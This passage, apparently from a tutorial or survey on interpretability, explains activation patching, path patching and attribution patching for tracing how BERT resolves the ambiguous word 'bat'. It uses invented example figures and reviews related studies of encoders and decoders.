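Activation patching tests whether a direction or attention head that seems suited to separating the senses of "bat" actually influences BERT's predictions. The method replaces an internal value in one run of the network with the corresponding value from a run on another sentence, then measures how the output changes. No one appears to have published such an experiment on homonyms in BERT. The closest experiments are on ambiguous pronouns in another encoder and ambiguous words in decoders.

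### One swap, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure. For the pair "The wooden bat was ___." and "The hungry bat was ___.", it works like this:

1. Run BERT on the "hungry" sentence and save every token's hidden vector after every layer.
2. Run BERT on the "wooden" sentence, but pause after one layer, say layer 4.
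3. Replace the vector at "bat" with the one saved from the same position and layer of the "hungry" run. Leave all other vectors alone.
4. Let layers 5 to 12 finish the computation.
5. Compute the log-odds of "broken" against "asleep" in the blank.

In the invented figures used earlier, the log-odds were 3.7 after "wooden" and −2.7 after "hungry". Suppose the run with the swapped vector gives 1.8. The share of the cue's effect that the swap has transferred is

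$$T = \frac{L(\text{wooden}) - L(\text{swapped})}{L(\text{wooden}) - L(\text{hungry})} = \frac{3.7 - 1.8}{3.7 + 2.7} \approx 0.30$$

$T$ is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if BERT now predicts as it does after "hungry". Since the swap changed only the vector at "bat", layers 5 to 12 must have used cue-dependent information from that vector.

Swapping a complete hidden vector also avoids the problem of BERT's repeated normalisation, because both vectors have already been through the same steps. The sentence has eight tokens, including the full stop, [CLS] and [SEP], so testing every position after each of the 12 layers takes 96 swaps in one direction.

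Heimersheim and Nanda prefer log-odds to probabilities for this kind of measurement. Components mostly add fixed amounts to the scores from which the network computes probabilities, and adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can also change which position looks important. For factual questions put to the decoder GPT-J, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of the subject tends to look more important when measured with probabilities than with log-odds.

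Log-odds can also mislead, because damage can look like transfer. If a swap only disrupted BERT's processing until "broken" and "asleep" were equally likely, the score would drop from 3.7 to 0, and $T$ would be 0.58. One therefore has to check that "asleep" has become more likely, not just that "broken" has become less likely. Inserting a "bat" vector from an unrelated sentence would show how much of the change is damage.

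### Why the swap has to be at the ambiguous word

For some swaps, the architecture alone determines the result:

| Position of the swap | $T$ before layer 1 | $T$ after layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | 1 | 0 |
| "bat" | 0 | 0 |
| "was" | 0 | 0 |
| The blank | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the cue's activation before layer 1 is the same as changing the cue in the sentence, so it transfers the whole effect. Swapping the blank's activation after layer 12 also transfers the whole effect, because BERT computes its prediction for the blank from that vector alone. Neither result shows how information gets from the cue to the blank.

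At "bat", $T$ has to start and end at zero, because the input vectors for "bat" are identical in both sentences and nothing reads from "bat" after the last layer. If $T$ rises in between, some of the cue's effect passes through "bat". If it stays at zero, BERT probably moves the information from "wooden" directly to the blank or through other tokens.

A swap after a single layer can underestimate this route, because "wooden" is still in the sentence and heads in later layers can copy it into the swapped vector. To prevent that, one can replace the vector at "bat" after every layer. Doing this in both sentences gives four scores, again with invented numbers:

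| | "bat" vectors from the "wooden" run | "bat" vectors from the "hungry" run |
|---|---|---|
| **"Wooden" sentence** | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| **"Hungry" sentence** | −0.9 | −2.7 |

Changing only the vectors at "bat" moves the score by 2.5 in the "wooden" sentence and by 1.8 in the "hungry" one. Changing the cue while holding the vectors at "bat" fixed moves it by 4.6 or 3.9, depending on the sentence. In this example, most of the cue's effect does not pass through the ambiguous word.

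### Copying in either direction

Patching experiments often compare a sentence in which the model shows some behaviour with one in which it doesn't. Copying a value from the first sentence into the second tests whether that value is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying from the second into the first tests whether the value being replaced was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give very different results.

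With "wooden" and "hungry", every swap does both things at once, since it removes evidence for the club and adds evidence for the animal. A neutral sentence such as "The other bat was ___." separates them. Suppose information about the cue can reach the blank directly or through "bat". What the swaps reveal depends on how BERT combines the two routes:

| How the routes combine | Copy "bat" from the "wooden" run into the neutral run | Copy "bat" from the neutral run into the "wooden" run |
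|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | BERT now favours "broken" | No change, because the direct route still works |
| Both are needed | No change, because the direct route is missing | BERT no longer favours "broken" |

Someone who copied in only one direction would miss the route through "bat" in one of the two cases.

Swaps also reveal only the components that behave differently in the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the second text is two random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing.

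The "bat" pair keeps the ambiguous word and changes only the cue, so restoring a single head could be enough. But sense-blind neurons have nearly the same value in both runs, so swapping those values does almost nothing, even if disambiguation depends on these neurons. Finding them would require a second sentence with a different noun, such as "The wooden chair was ___."

### When other components make up for the change

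Swapping or removing a single head can also have little effect because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer was removed, another increased its contribution. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing the layer still had a visible effect, but a much smaller one.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect for single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and also found it in models of other sizes and families. The effect was common among heads in the later layers. The compensation was incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable change.

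*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that the components that compensate for a removed head are active all along, whereas the usual explanation is that backup heads switch on when the main ones fail. Suppose a head adds 2 to the log-odds for the club, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.3 for every 1 that the head adds. Together they contribute 1.4. Removing the head also removes the neuron's opposition, so the score falls by 1.4 instead of 2. The 0.6 difference looks like the effect of a backup, even though no component has switched on.

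To tell these explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the original signal by degrees. They used models that judge statements true or false, and pairs of statements that differ in one attribute. In their scale, $\lambda = 1$ leaves the signal at its normal value, $\lambda = -1$ gives it the value from the other statement, and $\lambda = 0$ puts it halfway between. A component that switches on only after a failure should show a bend at some point. Most of them followed a straight line:

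$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma \lambda$$

$E$ is the later component's contribution to the right answer, and $E_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 components in four decoders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

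This is good evidence that some apparent backup is ordinary opposition, but it doesn't show how common that is. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they note that the ratio of opposing to reinforcing components depends on this selection. The line also holds only within the range of values that the two statements produce.

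The distinction affects what belongs in a circuit. A component that always opposes the club signal is part of how BERT normally processes "bat", while a true backup does nothing until a researcher interferes. The graded method is easy to adapt. If $x_w$ and $x_h$ are the vectors for "bat" in the "wooden" and "hungry" runs, one can insert

$$x(\lambda) = \frac{x_w + x_h}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x_w - x_h)$$

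for several values of $\lambda$ and see whether each later component responds in proportion or suddenly.

Compensation is a smaller problem for swaps of whole hidden vectors than for swaps of single heads. The vector at "bat" after layer 4 contains everything that the heads in the first four layers have copied there, so swapping it replaces the contributions of heads that do the same job together.

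### Ambiguous pronouns in ALBERT

The most detailed patching study of ambiguity in an encoder is about pronouns. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two names in its place. They built 200 pairs of this kind and rewrote each one for three further conditions:

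| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Context only | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available. |
| Context and grammar | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available. |
| Grammar only | They tried to call George but ___ weren't / wasn't ___. |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't accessible / available. |

When BERT-Base had only the context to go on, it preferred the right noun in both sentences of a pair 11.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% when grammar gave the answer. Changing the context moved its preference in the right direction in 59.5% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The largest version of ALBERT, a later encoder based on BERT, preferred the right noun in both sentences in 31.5% of pairs, and its preference moved in the right direction in 81.5%. People answered correctly about 94% of the time.

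Yamakoshi and colleagues concentrated on ALBERT because BERT's 22 correct pairs were too few to study its successes. ALBERT also uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so researchers can follow each of its 64 heads from layer to layer.

The experiment swapped one token's vector at a time between the two sentences and measured the change in the log-odds of the two nouns, averaged over both directions of the swap. The main analysis used 58 pairs that ALBERT got strictly right in both the context and the grammar condition. Swapping the cue in early layers largely reversed the prediction, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps had a significant effect from layer 6 at the masked pronoun, from layer 7 at the remaining words and from layer 9 at the two candidate nouns. Swaps between synonyms had no significant effect at any position, so the network was responding to more than a change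 of word.

When only grammar gave the answer, the masked position had the largest effect from about layer 7, which suggests that the information took a shorter route, more or less directly from the verb to the pronoun. With context alone, the candidate nouns still had a larger effect than the masked position as late as layer 11.

Next, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped activations one head at a time, testing each head's output, queries, keys and values separately. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and position. They used the heads with the strongest effects to work out a rough route for the information. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from the cue to other words in the sentence, heads 45 and 53 bring it to the candidate nouns, and in the last layer, head 60 attends from the masked pronoun to one of the two nouns.

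The order of these steps is less certain than the summary suggests. Swaps at the masked pronoun mattered one layer earlier than swaps at the other words and three layers earlier than swaps at the nouns, so some information probably reaches the pronoun directly as well as by the longer route. The layers in which the heads are active also overlap, and head 8 is still copying from the cue in layer 10.

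Yamakoshi and colleagues had hoped to find evidence that the network builds a model of the situation, such as a caller who may or may not succeed, but they acknowledge that it might rely on simpler associations between words. Something that "was tasty" is more likely to be a pie than a boat, whatever the rest of the sentence describes. They checked whether the cue's input vector was more similar to the right noun's than to the wrong noun's, and this gave the right answer for only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT had solved in the context condition. That makes the simplest shortcut unlikely, but ALBERT could have learned associations that the similarity of two input vectors doesn't reflect. Giving ALBERT only "___ was tasty" would be a stricter test.

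They also warn that swapping one head at a time treats heads that only work together as separate contributors, and misses heads that can replace one another. They found that the model uses partly different heads for context and grammar, but call this finding "highly exploratory".

For homonyms, the early part of the route is more relevant than the end. Head 60 can resolve the pronoun by attending to Paul or to George because the names are at different positions. The two senses of "bat" are at the same position, so no head can choose between them by attending to one or the other, and the choice has to take place within the vector at that position.

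It is also unclear whether BERT-Base uses the longer route. In supplementary results, Yamakoshi and colleagues found that information flows from the cue to the masked pronoun in every model they tested. They report the additional flow through the nouns and other words only for the larger RoBERTa and for every ALBERT model except the smallest. BERT-Base may lack this route, or it may have solved too few pairs for the route to be detectable.

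### Swaps between the meanings of a homonym

The vector swaps of Scott and colleagues, mentioned earlier for GPT-2 small, are patching experiments on homonyms themselves. The study also covered two larger decoders, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The homonym had to be at the same position in both sentences, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". After selection, 66 to 86 pairs remained for each model. (The pair for "bat" did not pass the selection for any of the three.)

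The table gives the share of the ten most likely next words that matched those of the sentence supplying the vector. The ranges cover the two directions of copying:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The late-layer figures are much weaker evidence than they look for Scott and colleagues' conclusion that the late-layer vectors determine how the model acts on the word's meaning. A swap after the last layer can affect only the prediction made at the swapped position, so transfer of 95% or more in late layers implies that the study measured the next-word prediction at the homonym itself. Copying the final vector at that position always copies the prediction too, for any word in any two sentences, just as swapping the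 blank's vector after layer 12 does in BERT.

An overlap of about 0.3 after an early swap may already have been there, because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose ten most likely next words overlapped by less than 0.4 before any swap. The overlap therefore doesn't show that a third of the prediction had transferred.

Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. In GPT-2, swapping the homonym's vector after the fifth to ninth layers transferred most of the prediction, even though the remaining layers could still read the original context from earlier words. By that stage, the vector already contains most of what the model will use to predict the next word. The same may be true of unambiguous words, but the experiment didn't test a word like "chair" in two contexts.

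Many pairs also differ in grammar. In "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight", different words are likely to follow "book" because it is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second. A swap could transfer only the part of speech and no other information about the meaning.

With BERT, one could run a cleaner version of this experiment by swapping the vector at "bat" but reading the prediction at the blank. A late swap then couldn't transfer the answer automatically.

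### Two copies of one noun

Even a swap that avoids this problem may not transfer a word's sense. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) used a word with only one relevant meaning. In the first sentence of a typical prompt, Maria will go to France or Spain if she goes for physics, and to Germany or France if she goes for math. The next sentence lists the countries again, so one "France" corresponds to physics and the other to math. A final sentence starts "She will go to France", which could continue with "for physics" or "for math".

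They copied the vector from each of the two listed occurrences of "France" into the final one. The vector from the "France" paired with physics made "physics" a more likely continuation, and the other vector made "math" more likely. The same effect appeared across a wide range of decoders. Because the word was the same each time, the difference must have come from context stored in its vector.

This is better evidence than the late-layer swaps of Scott and colleagues. "Physics" and "math" come after "for", so the model has to pass information from the swapped vector to a later position to predict them. The result shows that a network can store context at a noun and use it afterwards. BERT would have to do the same at "bat" for the route through that word to matter.

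But "France" is the same country in both cases. The vector carried a link to physics or to maths. Similarly, swapping "bat" between the "wooden" and "hungry" sentences might transfer only the information that something is hungry, which would be enough to favour "asleep". A high $T$ at "bat" would then show that information from the cue passes through the word, but not that BERT has selected the animal meaning.

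### What these studies predict for BERT

There is one closely related result from BERT-Base itself, on grammatical number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", where BERT has to choose "goes" over "go". Instead of swapping vectors, they erased the information about number. They trained a linear probe to read number from the vectors, removed the direction $\theta$ that the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could find it:

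$$x' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right) x$$

Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT's representations after different layers. If BERT then chose the wrong verb form more often, it had been using the information they removed. They found that number moves from the noun to the masked verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. They also found that BERT represents number in different directions for nouns and verbs.

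If BERT treats word sense similarly, $T$ at "bat" should rise over the first few layers, as attention brings in the cue, and fall again somewhere between layers 3 and 8, as the information moves to other positions. The fall might come later than it does for number, because "boy" is singular from the start, while the model has to work out the sense of "bat" from another word. Swapping "was" should also have some effect, since the information may pass through that position on its way to the blank. A direction that separates the senses at "bat" may not separate them at other positions.

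The pronoun results suggest a different outcome, in which BERT-Base mainly copies the cue straight to the blank and $T$ at "bat" stays low in every layer. This is quite likely for "wooden" and "hungry", because each cue favours the right answer on its own. A low $T$ for this pair would therefore not show that BERT leaves "bat" ambiguous.

The sentence "The fruit bat was ___." gives a more decisive test, because "fruit" by itself should favour "ripe" and not "asleep". One would copy the vector at "bat" from this sentence into "The wooden bat was ___." after each layer in turn. If neither "ripe" nor "asleep" becomes more likely, later layers use little of the information that "bat" has received from its context. If "ripe" becomes more likely, the vector carries mainly information about the word "fruit". If "asleep" becomes more likely, the vector contains what BERT needs to infer that the bat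 is an animal.

The last result would still leave one question open. The copied vector contains both "bat" and a trace of "fruit", and later layers might be what combines them. To test whether the sense is already there, one can copy only the part of the vector that separates the senses. Take the average vector for "bat" after animal cues such as "furry" and "hungry", subtract the average after club cues such as "baseball" and "aluminium", and scale the difference to length 1. With this direction $d$, the vector $x_f$ from the "fruit" sentence and the vector $x_w$ from the "wooden" sentence, the new vector is

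$$x' = x_w + \big(d \cdot (x_f - x_w)\big)\, d$$

Neither "fruit" nor "wooden" was used to compute $d$, so the direction can't simply record those two words. If this small change raises BERT's score for "asleep" much more than an equally large change in a random direction does, then by that layer BERT has represented "fruit bat" as an animal at the word "bat" itself, in a form that later layers use. The sense would be in place no later than the first layer where this works.

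The test needs many homonyms, several cues for each sense and the same swaps on unambiguous nouns. If swaps at "bat" have little effect, it also needs swaps at several positions together. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) shows why, using prompts in which the rules of a game redefine a familiar word as its opposite. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the old meaning interfered with the new one. The researchers tried to remove this interference by copying in vectors from a version of the prompt with a more neutral word. The most effective pair of positions was always the word in its definition and the same word in the later question. Adding a third position, the new meaning given in the definition, removed nearly all of the interference. The equivalent in BERT would be to swap "bat" and "was" together. If swapping both has a much larger effect than the sum of their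 separate effects, each position can make up for a change at the other.

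## Tracing the connections between the parts

Suppose swaps have shown that three components matter in "The wooden bat was ___." An early head in layer 2 copies from "wooden" to "bat", the feed-forward layer in layer 4 changes the vector at "bat", and a late head in layer 7 copies from "bat" to the blank. At least two different circuits fit these findings. The components might form a chain, in which the feed-forward layer combines the cue with "bat" and the late head copies the result to the blank. Or the late head might copy the information about "wooden" unchanged from the early head, while the feed-forward layer's output reaches the blank through some other head. The late head depends on a meaning computed at "bat" only in the chain, but swapping any one of the three components could have the same effect in both circuits.

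### Testing one connection

Path patching changes the information that travels along one connection and leaves the rest as it was. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, joined by residual connections:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times in this formula, once for each path from input to output. Giving each occurrence its own label makes it possible to change them separately:

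$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting $x_3$ to the "hungry" sentence and the other three inputs to the "wooden" sentence tests whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$. If the final output stays the same, $f_1$ does not use it, even if both layers are important on their own.

A full transformer has too many paths to write out, so *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the method, uses four runs to test a connection from a sender to a receiver. The first two runs process one sentence each and save all the internal values. The third repeats the original sentence with the sender's output taken from the other sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. This produces the input the receiver would get if only the sender had changed. The fourth run gives the receiver that input, computes everything after it normally, and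 measures the prediction. The receiver can be a later head's query, key or value, so the test can show whether the sender affects where the later head attends or what it copies.

In the third run, the feed-forward layers are not frozen, so a "direct" connection between two heads can include any feed-forward layers between them. For homonyms, this would hide the most interesting step, so researchers would have to freeze those layers too, except for the one under test.

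A list of the right components can leave out many of the connections between them, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in a small model that continues repeated phrases. If "Nathan" appears earlier in a text, for example, the model completes a later "N" with "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two kinds of head. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find what followed "N" earlier. The connections in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the copying heads when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed no others. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about nearby tokens raised this to 48.6%.

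### A possible route from the cue to the blank

The same method can send a change along a whole chain. For the route from "wooden" through "bat" to the blank, it would work like this:

1. Run BERT on the "wooden" and "hungry" sentences and save all the internal values.
2. In the "wooden" sentence, recompute what the early head adds to "bat", using the value vector it would have copied from "hungry".
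3. Recompute the output of the layer 4 feed-forward layer at "bat", changing only the early head's contribution to its input.
4. Recompute the value vector that the late head takes from "bat", changing only the feed-forward layer's contribution.
5. Add the late head's new output at the blank, let the remaining layers run, and compute the log-odds of "broken" against "asleep".

If the chain lowers the score from the invented 3.7 to 2.9, it accounts for 0.8 of the total difference of 6.4, or about 13%.

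Skipping step 3 and sending the early head's change straight to the late head tests whether the feed-forward layer is needed. If this shorter route carries almost nothing, the late head depends on what the feed-forward layer computes, but if it carries 1.5, the late head mostly forwards the raw cue. Repeating both tests with "thing" in place of "bat" would show whether the route behaves differently for an ambiguous word.

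The effects of all the routes may not add up to 6.4. A neuron that responds only when two signals arrive together may stop responding when either is changed, so the same response is counted in both routes' effects. The early head's contribution passes through five of BERT's normalisation steps before it reaches the feed-forward layer in layer 4, and changing that contribution also slightly alters how each step rescales everything else. One can recompute these steps, as *Interpretability in the Wild* does, or hold the scaling fixed, but the choice affects the result and has to be the same throughout.

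### More routes in an encoder

In an encoder, each of the example's eight tokens can attend to all eight, which gives 64 query-key links per head and 9,216 across the 144 heads of BERT-Base. Left-to-right attention would give 36 per head, or 5,184 in all.

The difference grows much larger when links combine over several layers. If we track only the information's position after each layer, and not which head moved it, information from "wooden" can reach the blank through 364 sequences of positions in a 12-layer decoder, where it can only stay in place or move right. In an encoder, it can be at any of the eight positions after each of the first 11 layers, which gives $8^{11}$ sequences, or about 8.6 billion. Most of these surely carry almost no information, but they include the round trips between "bat" and "wooden" that are impossible in a decoder.

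In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three BERT-based models that read a search query and a document together and score how well they match. Attention carried information in both directions between query and document through most of the layers, and both directions were important. The information then collected at the query's tokens and reached the marker that determines the score only in the last few layers. These models were trained further for search, and a query and a document are much longer than a cue and a noun. Still, a search for a homonym circuit in BERT should not assume that information moves only from the cue to the noun.

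### Scoring every connection at once

Testing connections individually takes at least one model run per connection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around 10,000 connections in GPT-2 small, without distinguishing token positions. BERT-Base, which has the same number of layers and heads, has 28,512 connections if we count each head's possible effect on the query, key and value of every head in a later layer, and 228,096 if we count each of the eight token positions separately. Modern hardware could test them all for one short pair of sentences, but a study of homonyms needs hundreds of pairs.

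Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $e$ be the value that travels along a connection in the "wooden" sentence and $e'$ the value in the "hungry" sentence. The method measures how sensitive the score $L$ is to a tiny change in $e$ and assumes that this sensitivity holds for the whole change:

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives the sensitivity for every connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used these sensitivities to rank the connections and kept the highest-ranked ones. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of sentences, however many connections there are. Overall, it was better than an automatic method based on real patching at recovering circuits that researchers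 had worked out by hand.

The individual estimates were much less accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and they were typically too large by about a factor of two. Rough estimates can be enough to separate important connections from unimportant ones, but they don't reliably measure how much each connection contributes.

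The estimate can also be far too small. Suppose a head divides its attention between "wooden" and the separator, and the score for "wooden" is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Replacing the key of "wooden" with that of "hungry" lowers the score by 8 and the weight by 0.88, to 0.12. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.02, which would make an important connection look negligible. *EAP-GP* (2025) calls this problem saturation and tries to avoid it by choosing a better path along which to measure the gradients.

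A simpler fix is to average the gradient over several points between the two values. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses five points, which in this example would give an estimate of 0.94, close to the true 0.88. Averaging also helps when the score measures how far the output has moved from the original. Such a score is at its minimum before anything changes, so its gradient there is zero, and using that point alone would give every connection an estimate of zero. The log-odds of "broken" against "asleep" do not have this problem.

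Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, not to the component itself. They estimate the error from the curvature $H$ of the score, and divide it by the original estimate $\hat\Delta$ to see how far that estimate can be trusted:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\top} H \delta \rvert}{2\,\lvert \hat\Delta \rvert}, \qquad \delta = e' - e$$

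A value near 0 means that the estimate is probably sound, and a value near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the value is about 4, a clear sign that the estimate may be wrong. But adding the curvature term raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10, so a change this large needs a correction in several steps. Zhang and Wang recommend scoring everything with the quick estimate and correcting only the doubtful cases. BERT-Base is small enough that one could instead test the doubtful cases, and all the highly ranked connections, by real patching.

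### Keeping track of position

Syed and colleagues' method gives each connection a single score for the whole sentence. For homonyms, this discards essential information, because the same head plays a different role when it copies information from the cue to "bat" than when it copies it straight to the blank.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result from ignoring position. A connection that raises the score at one position and lowers it at another can seem to have no effect, and one with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small, letting opposite effects cancel changed 17% of the connections in the top 1%, while changing only the sample of sentences changed 4%.

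Their method scores the links between positions separately for values, keys and queries. To score the key of "wooden" in a head that updates "bat", it recomputes the head's output $z$ with only that key changed, giving $z^*$, and uses the gradient for everything that follows:

$$\text{score} = (z^* - z) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

This step recalculates the softmax exactly, so it avoids the error in the example above, but saturation can still occur in later layers. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than one given earlier. Circuits that treated token positions separately had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits on this task, but reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

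In "The wooden bat was ___", the value score would show whether a head copies something different from "wooden" than from "hungry", and the key score would show whether the head attends to the two words differently. The query score for "bat" must be zero in the first layer, because the vector for "bat" is still the same in both sentences. The first layer where this score is clearly nonzero is therefore the first where the cue changes what "bat" attends to in a way that affects the prediction.

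Haklay and colleagues wrote their formulas for left-to-right models, where a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so adapting them to BERT means including later positions. To combine sentences of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with the same role. For homonyms, these could be the cue, the ambiguous word and the blank. The spans have to come in the same order in every sentence, so "The wooden bat was ___" and "The bat with the wooden handle was ___" would need separate analyses. Comparing those analyses would show whether BERT uses the same heads for cues before and after the ambiguous word.

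### What tracing has found in encoders

The published uses of edge attribution patching all seem to be on decoders, but researchers have traced paths in BERT with a related method. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how a six-layer BERT with eight heads per layer chooses between "is" and "are" at a masked position. They measured the influence of a path by multiplying the sensitivities of its successive steps, and searched greedily for the strongest path for each word, one layer at a time. In sentences such as "the farmers that the guard loves ___ happy", information about the subject stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where one head moved it to the blank.

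Across all the tasks, the strongest paths used residual connections for 75% of their steps and attention for the rest. Attention may still be important, because a path that crosses from one word to another just once in six layers uses residual connections for the other five steps, or 83% of the total.

The direct route for number seems to conflict with Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT-Base moves number to the verb mostly through other tokens. The models differ in size, and the greedy search keeps only one path per word, so it would miss an effect spread over many weaker paths. If the direct path from the cue to the blank is the strongest one for "bat", the search would keep only that path, even if most of the information takes longer ones.

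Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) give the most complete application of path patching to an encoder in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. They studied a 12-layer search model based on BERT and compared documents with and without one extra word that matched the query. Working backwards from the score, they found four heads in layer 11 that collect information from the query words. Two heads in layers 9 and 10 supply these four by spreading information about the rarer query words to the other query words. Further back, 13 heads in the first nine layers attend from query words to identical or similar words in the document.

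A simple formula based on this circuit predicted the model's scores with a median correlation of 0.84 on a dozen other datasets, so the circuit explains much of what the model does. But Lu and colleagues patched only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers for later work. That may be acceptable for matching words, which attention does well by itself, but for homonyms it would leave out the components most likely to combine "bat" with its cue.

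Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, used minimal pairs much like "wooden bat" and "hungry bat". They changed one gendered word in a document and investigated why a search model's score for that document changed. They report that the signal starts in the word's input vector, which had to be true because the documents differed nowhere else. In a six-layer model, the signal reached the output mainly through five heads in the last two layers, and these heads also carried information about whether the document's words matched the query. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced the effect of gender overall, but not in the pairs with the largest differences, where a neutral word such as "partner" also occurred in the query. A head that carries the cue to "bat" could easily have other functions too, in which case removing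 it would disturb more than the choice of meaning.

Such studies are rare, perhaps partly because they require a lot of computation. Vast and colleagues decided against path patching because it was too hard to scale to three models and many datasets. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by 60% to 93% by first discarding heads that seemed irrelevant to a task, though they tested this only on decoders. In GPT-2 small, this kind of filter kept about 86% of the heads that full path patching identified, so it may discard a few that matter.

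### Circuits made of features

A circuit made of heads and neurons is hard to read if a single head or neuron has several functions, even when every connection is right. Researchers therefore also build circuits from learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe two versions. In one, the sparse feature circuit, the nodes are autoencoder features, and researchers estimate the connections by removing features or using gradients. According to Gao and colleagues, such a circuit can need thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

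Attribution graphs use transcoders instead. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time:

$$\operatorname{FFN}(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the vector it adds, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. To calculate the connections, one freezes the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation steps at their values for the sentence under study. Everything between two features is then linear. If $M$ is the fixed matrix that carries a vector from feature $i$ to the layer and position of a later feature $j$, and $w_j$ is the direction that $j$ responds to, the direct effect is exactly

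$$f_i\; w_j^{\top} M d_i$$

Freezing would be particularly convenient for BERT because it turns the 24 normalisation steps into fixed linear ones, so researchers could simply add up the different components' contributions.

But because the attention weights are frozen, the graph does not explain them. A graph for "The wooden bat was ___" could show that information from "wooden" activates a club feature at "bat", but not why a head attended from "bat" to "wooden". This matters little if the head always attends to the preceding word, but if it selects words related to the meanings of "bat", the graph would leave out an important part of the disambiguation.

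The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ appears in the graph as separate error nodes with no interpretation. If these nodes supplied half of the input to the club feature, half of its explanation would be missing. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, transcoders trained on GPT-2 small with almost 590,000 features reached a token accuracy of 59%, so the features alone are an imperfect substitute for the feed-forward layers.

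Goodfire then built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a task that earlier work had partly explained by finding neurons that promote years later than the one in the sentence. The most influential feature in the graph seemed to do the same, but when the researchers changed the starting year, it still promoted large numbers, so it would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. A club feature found in a single sentence could be misleading in the same way, so it would need the same tests on new sentences as an autoencoder feature.

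### Models trained to be easy to read

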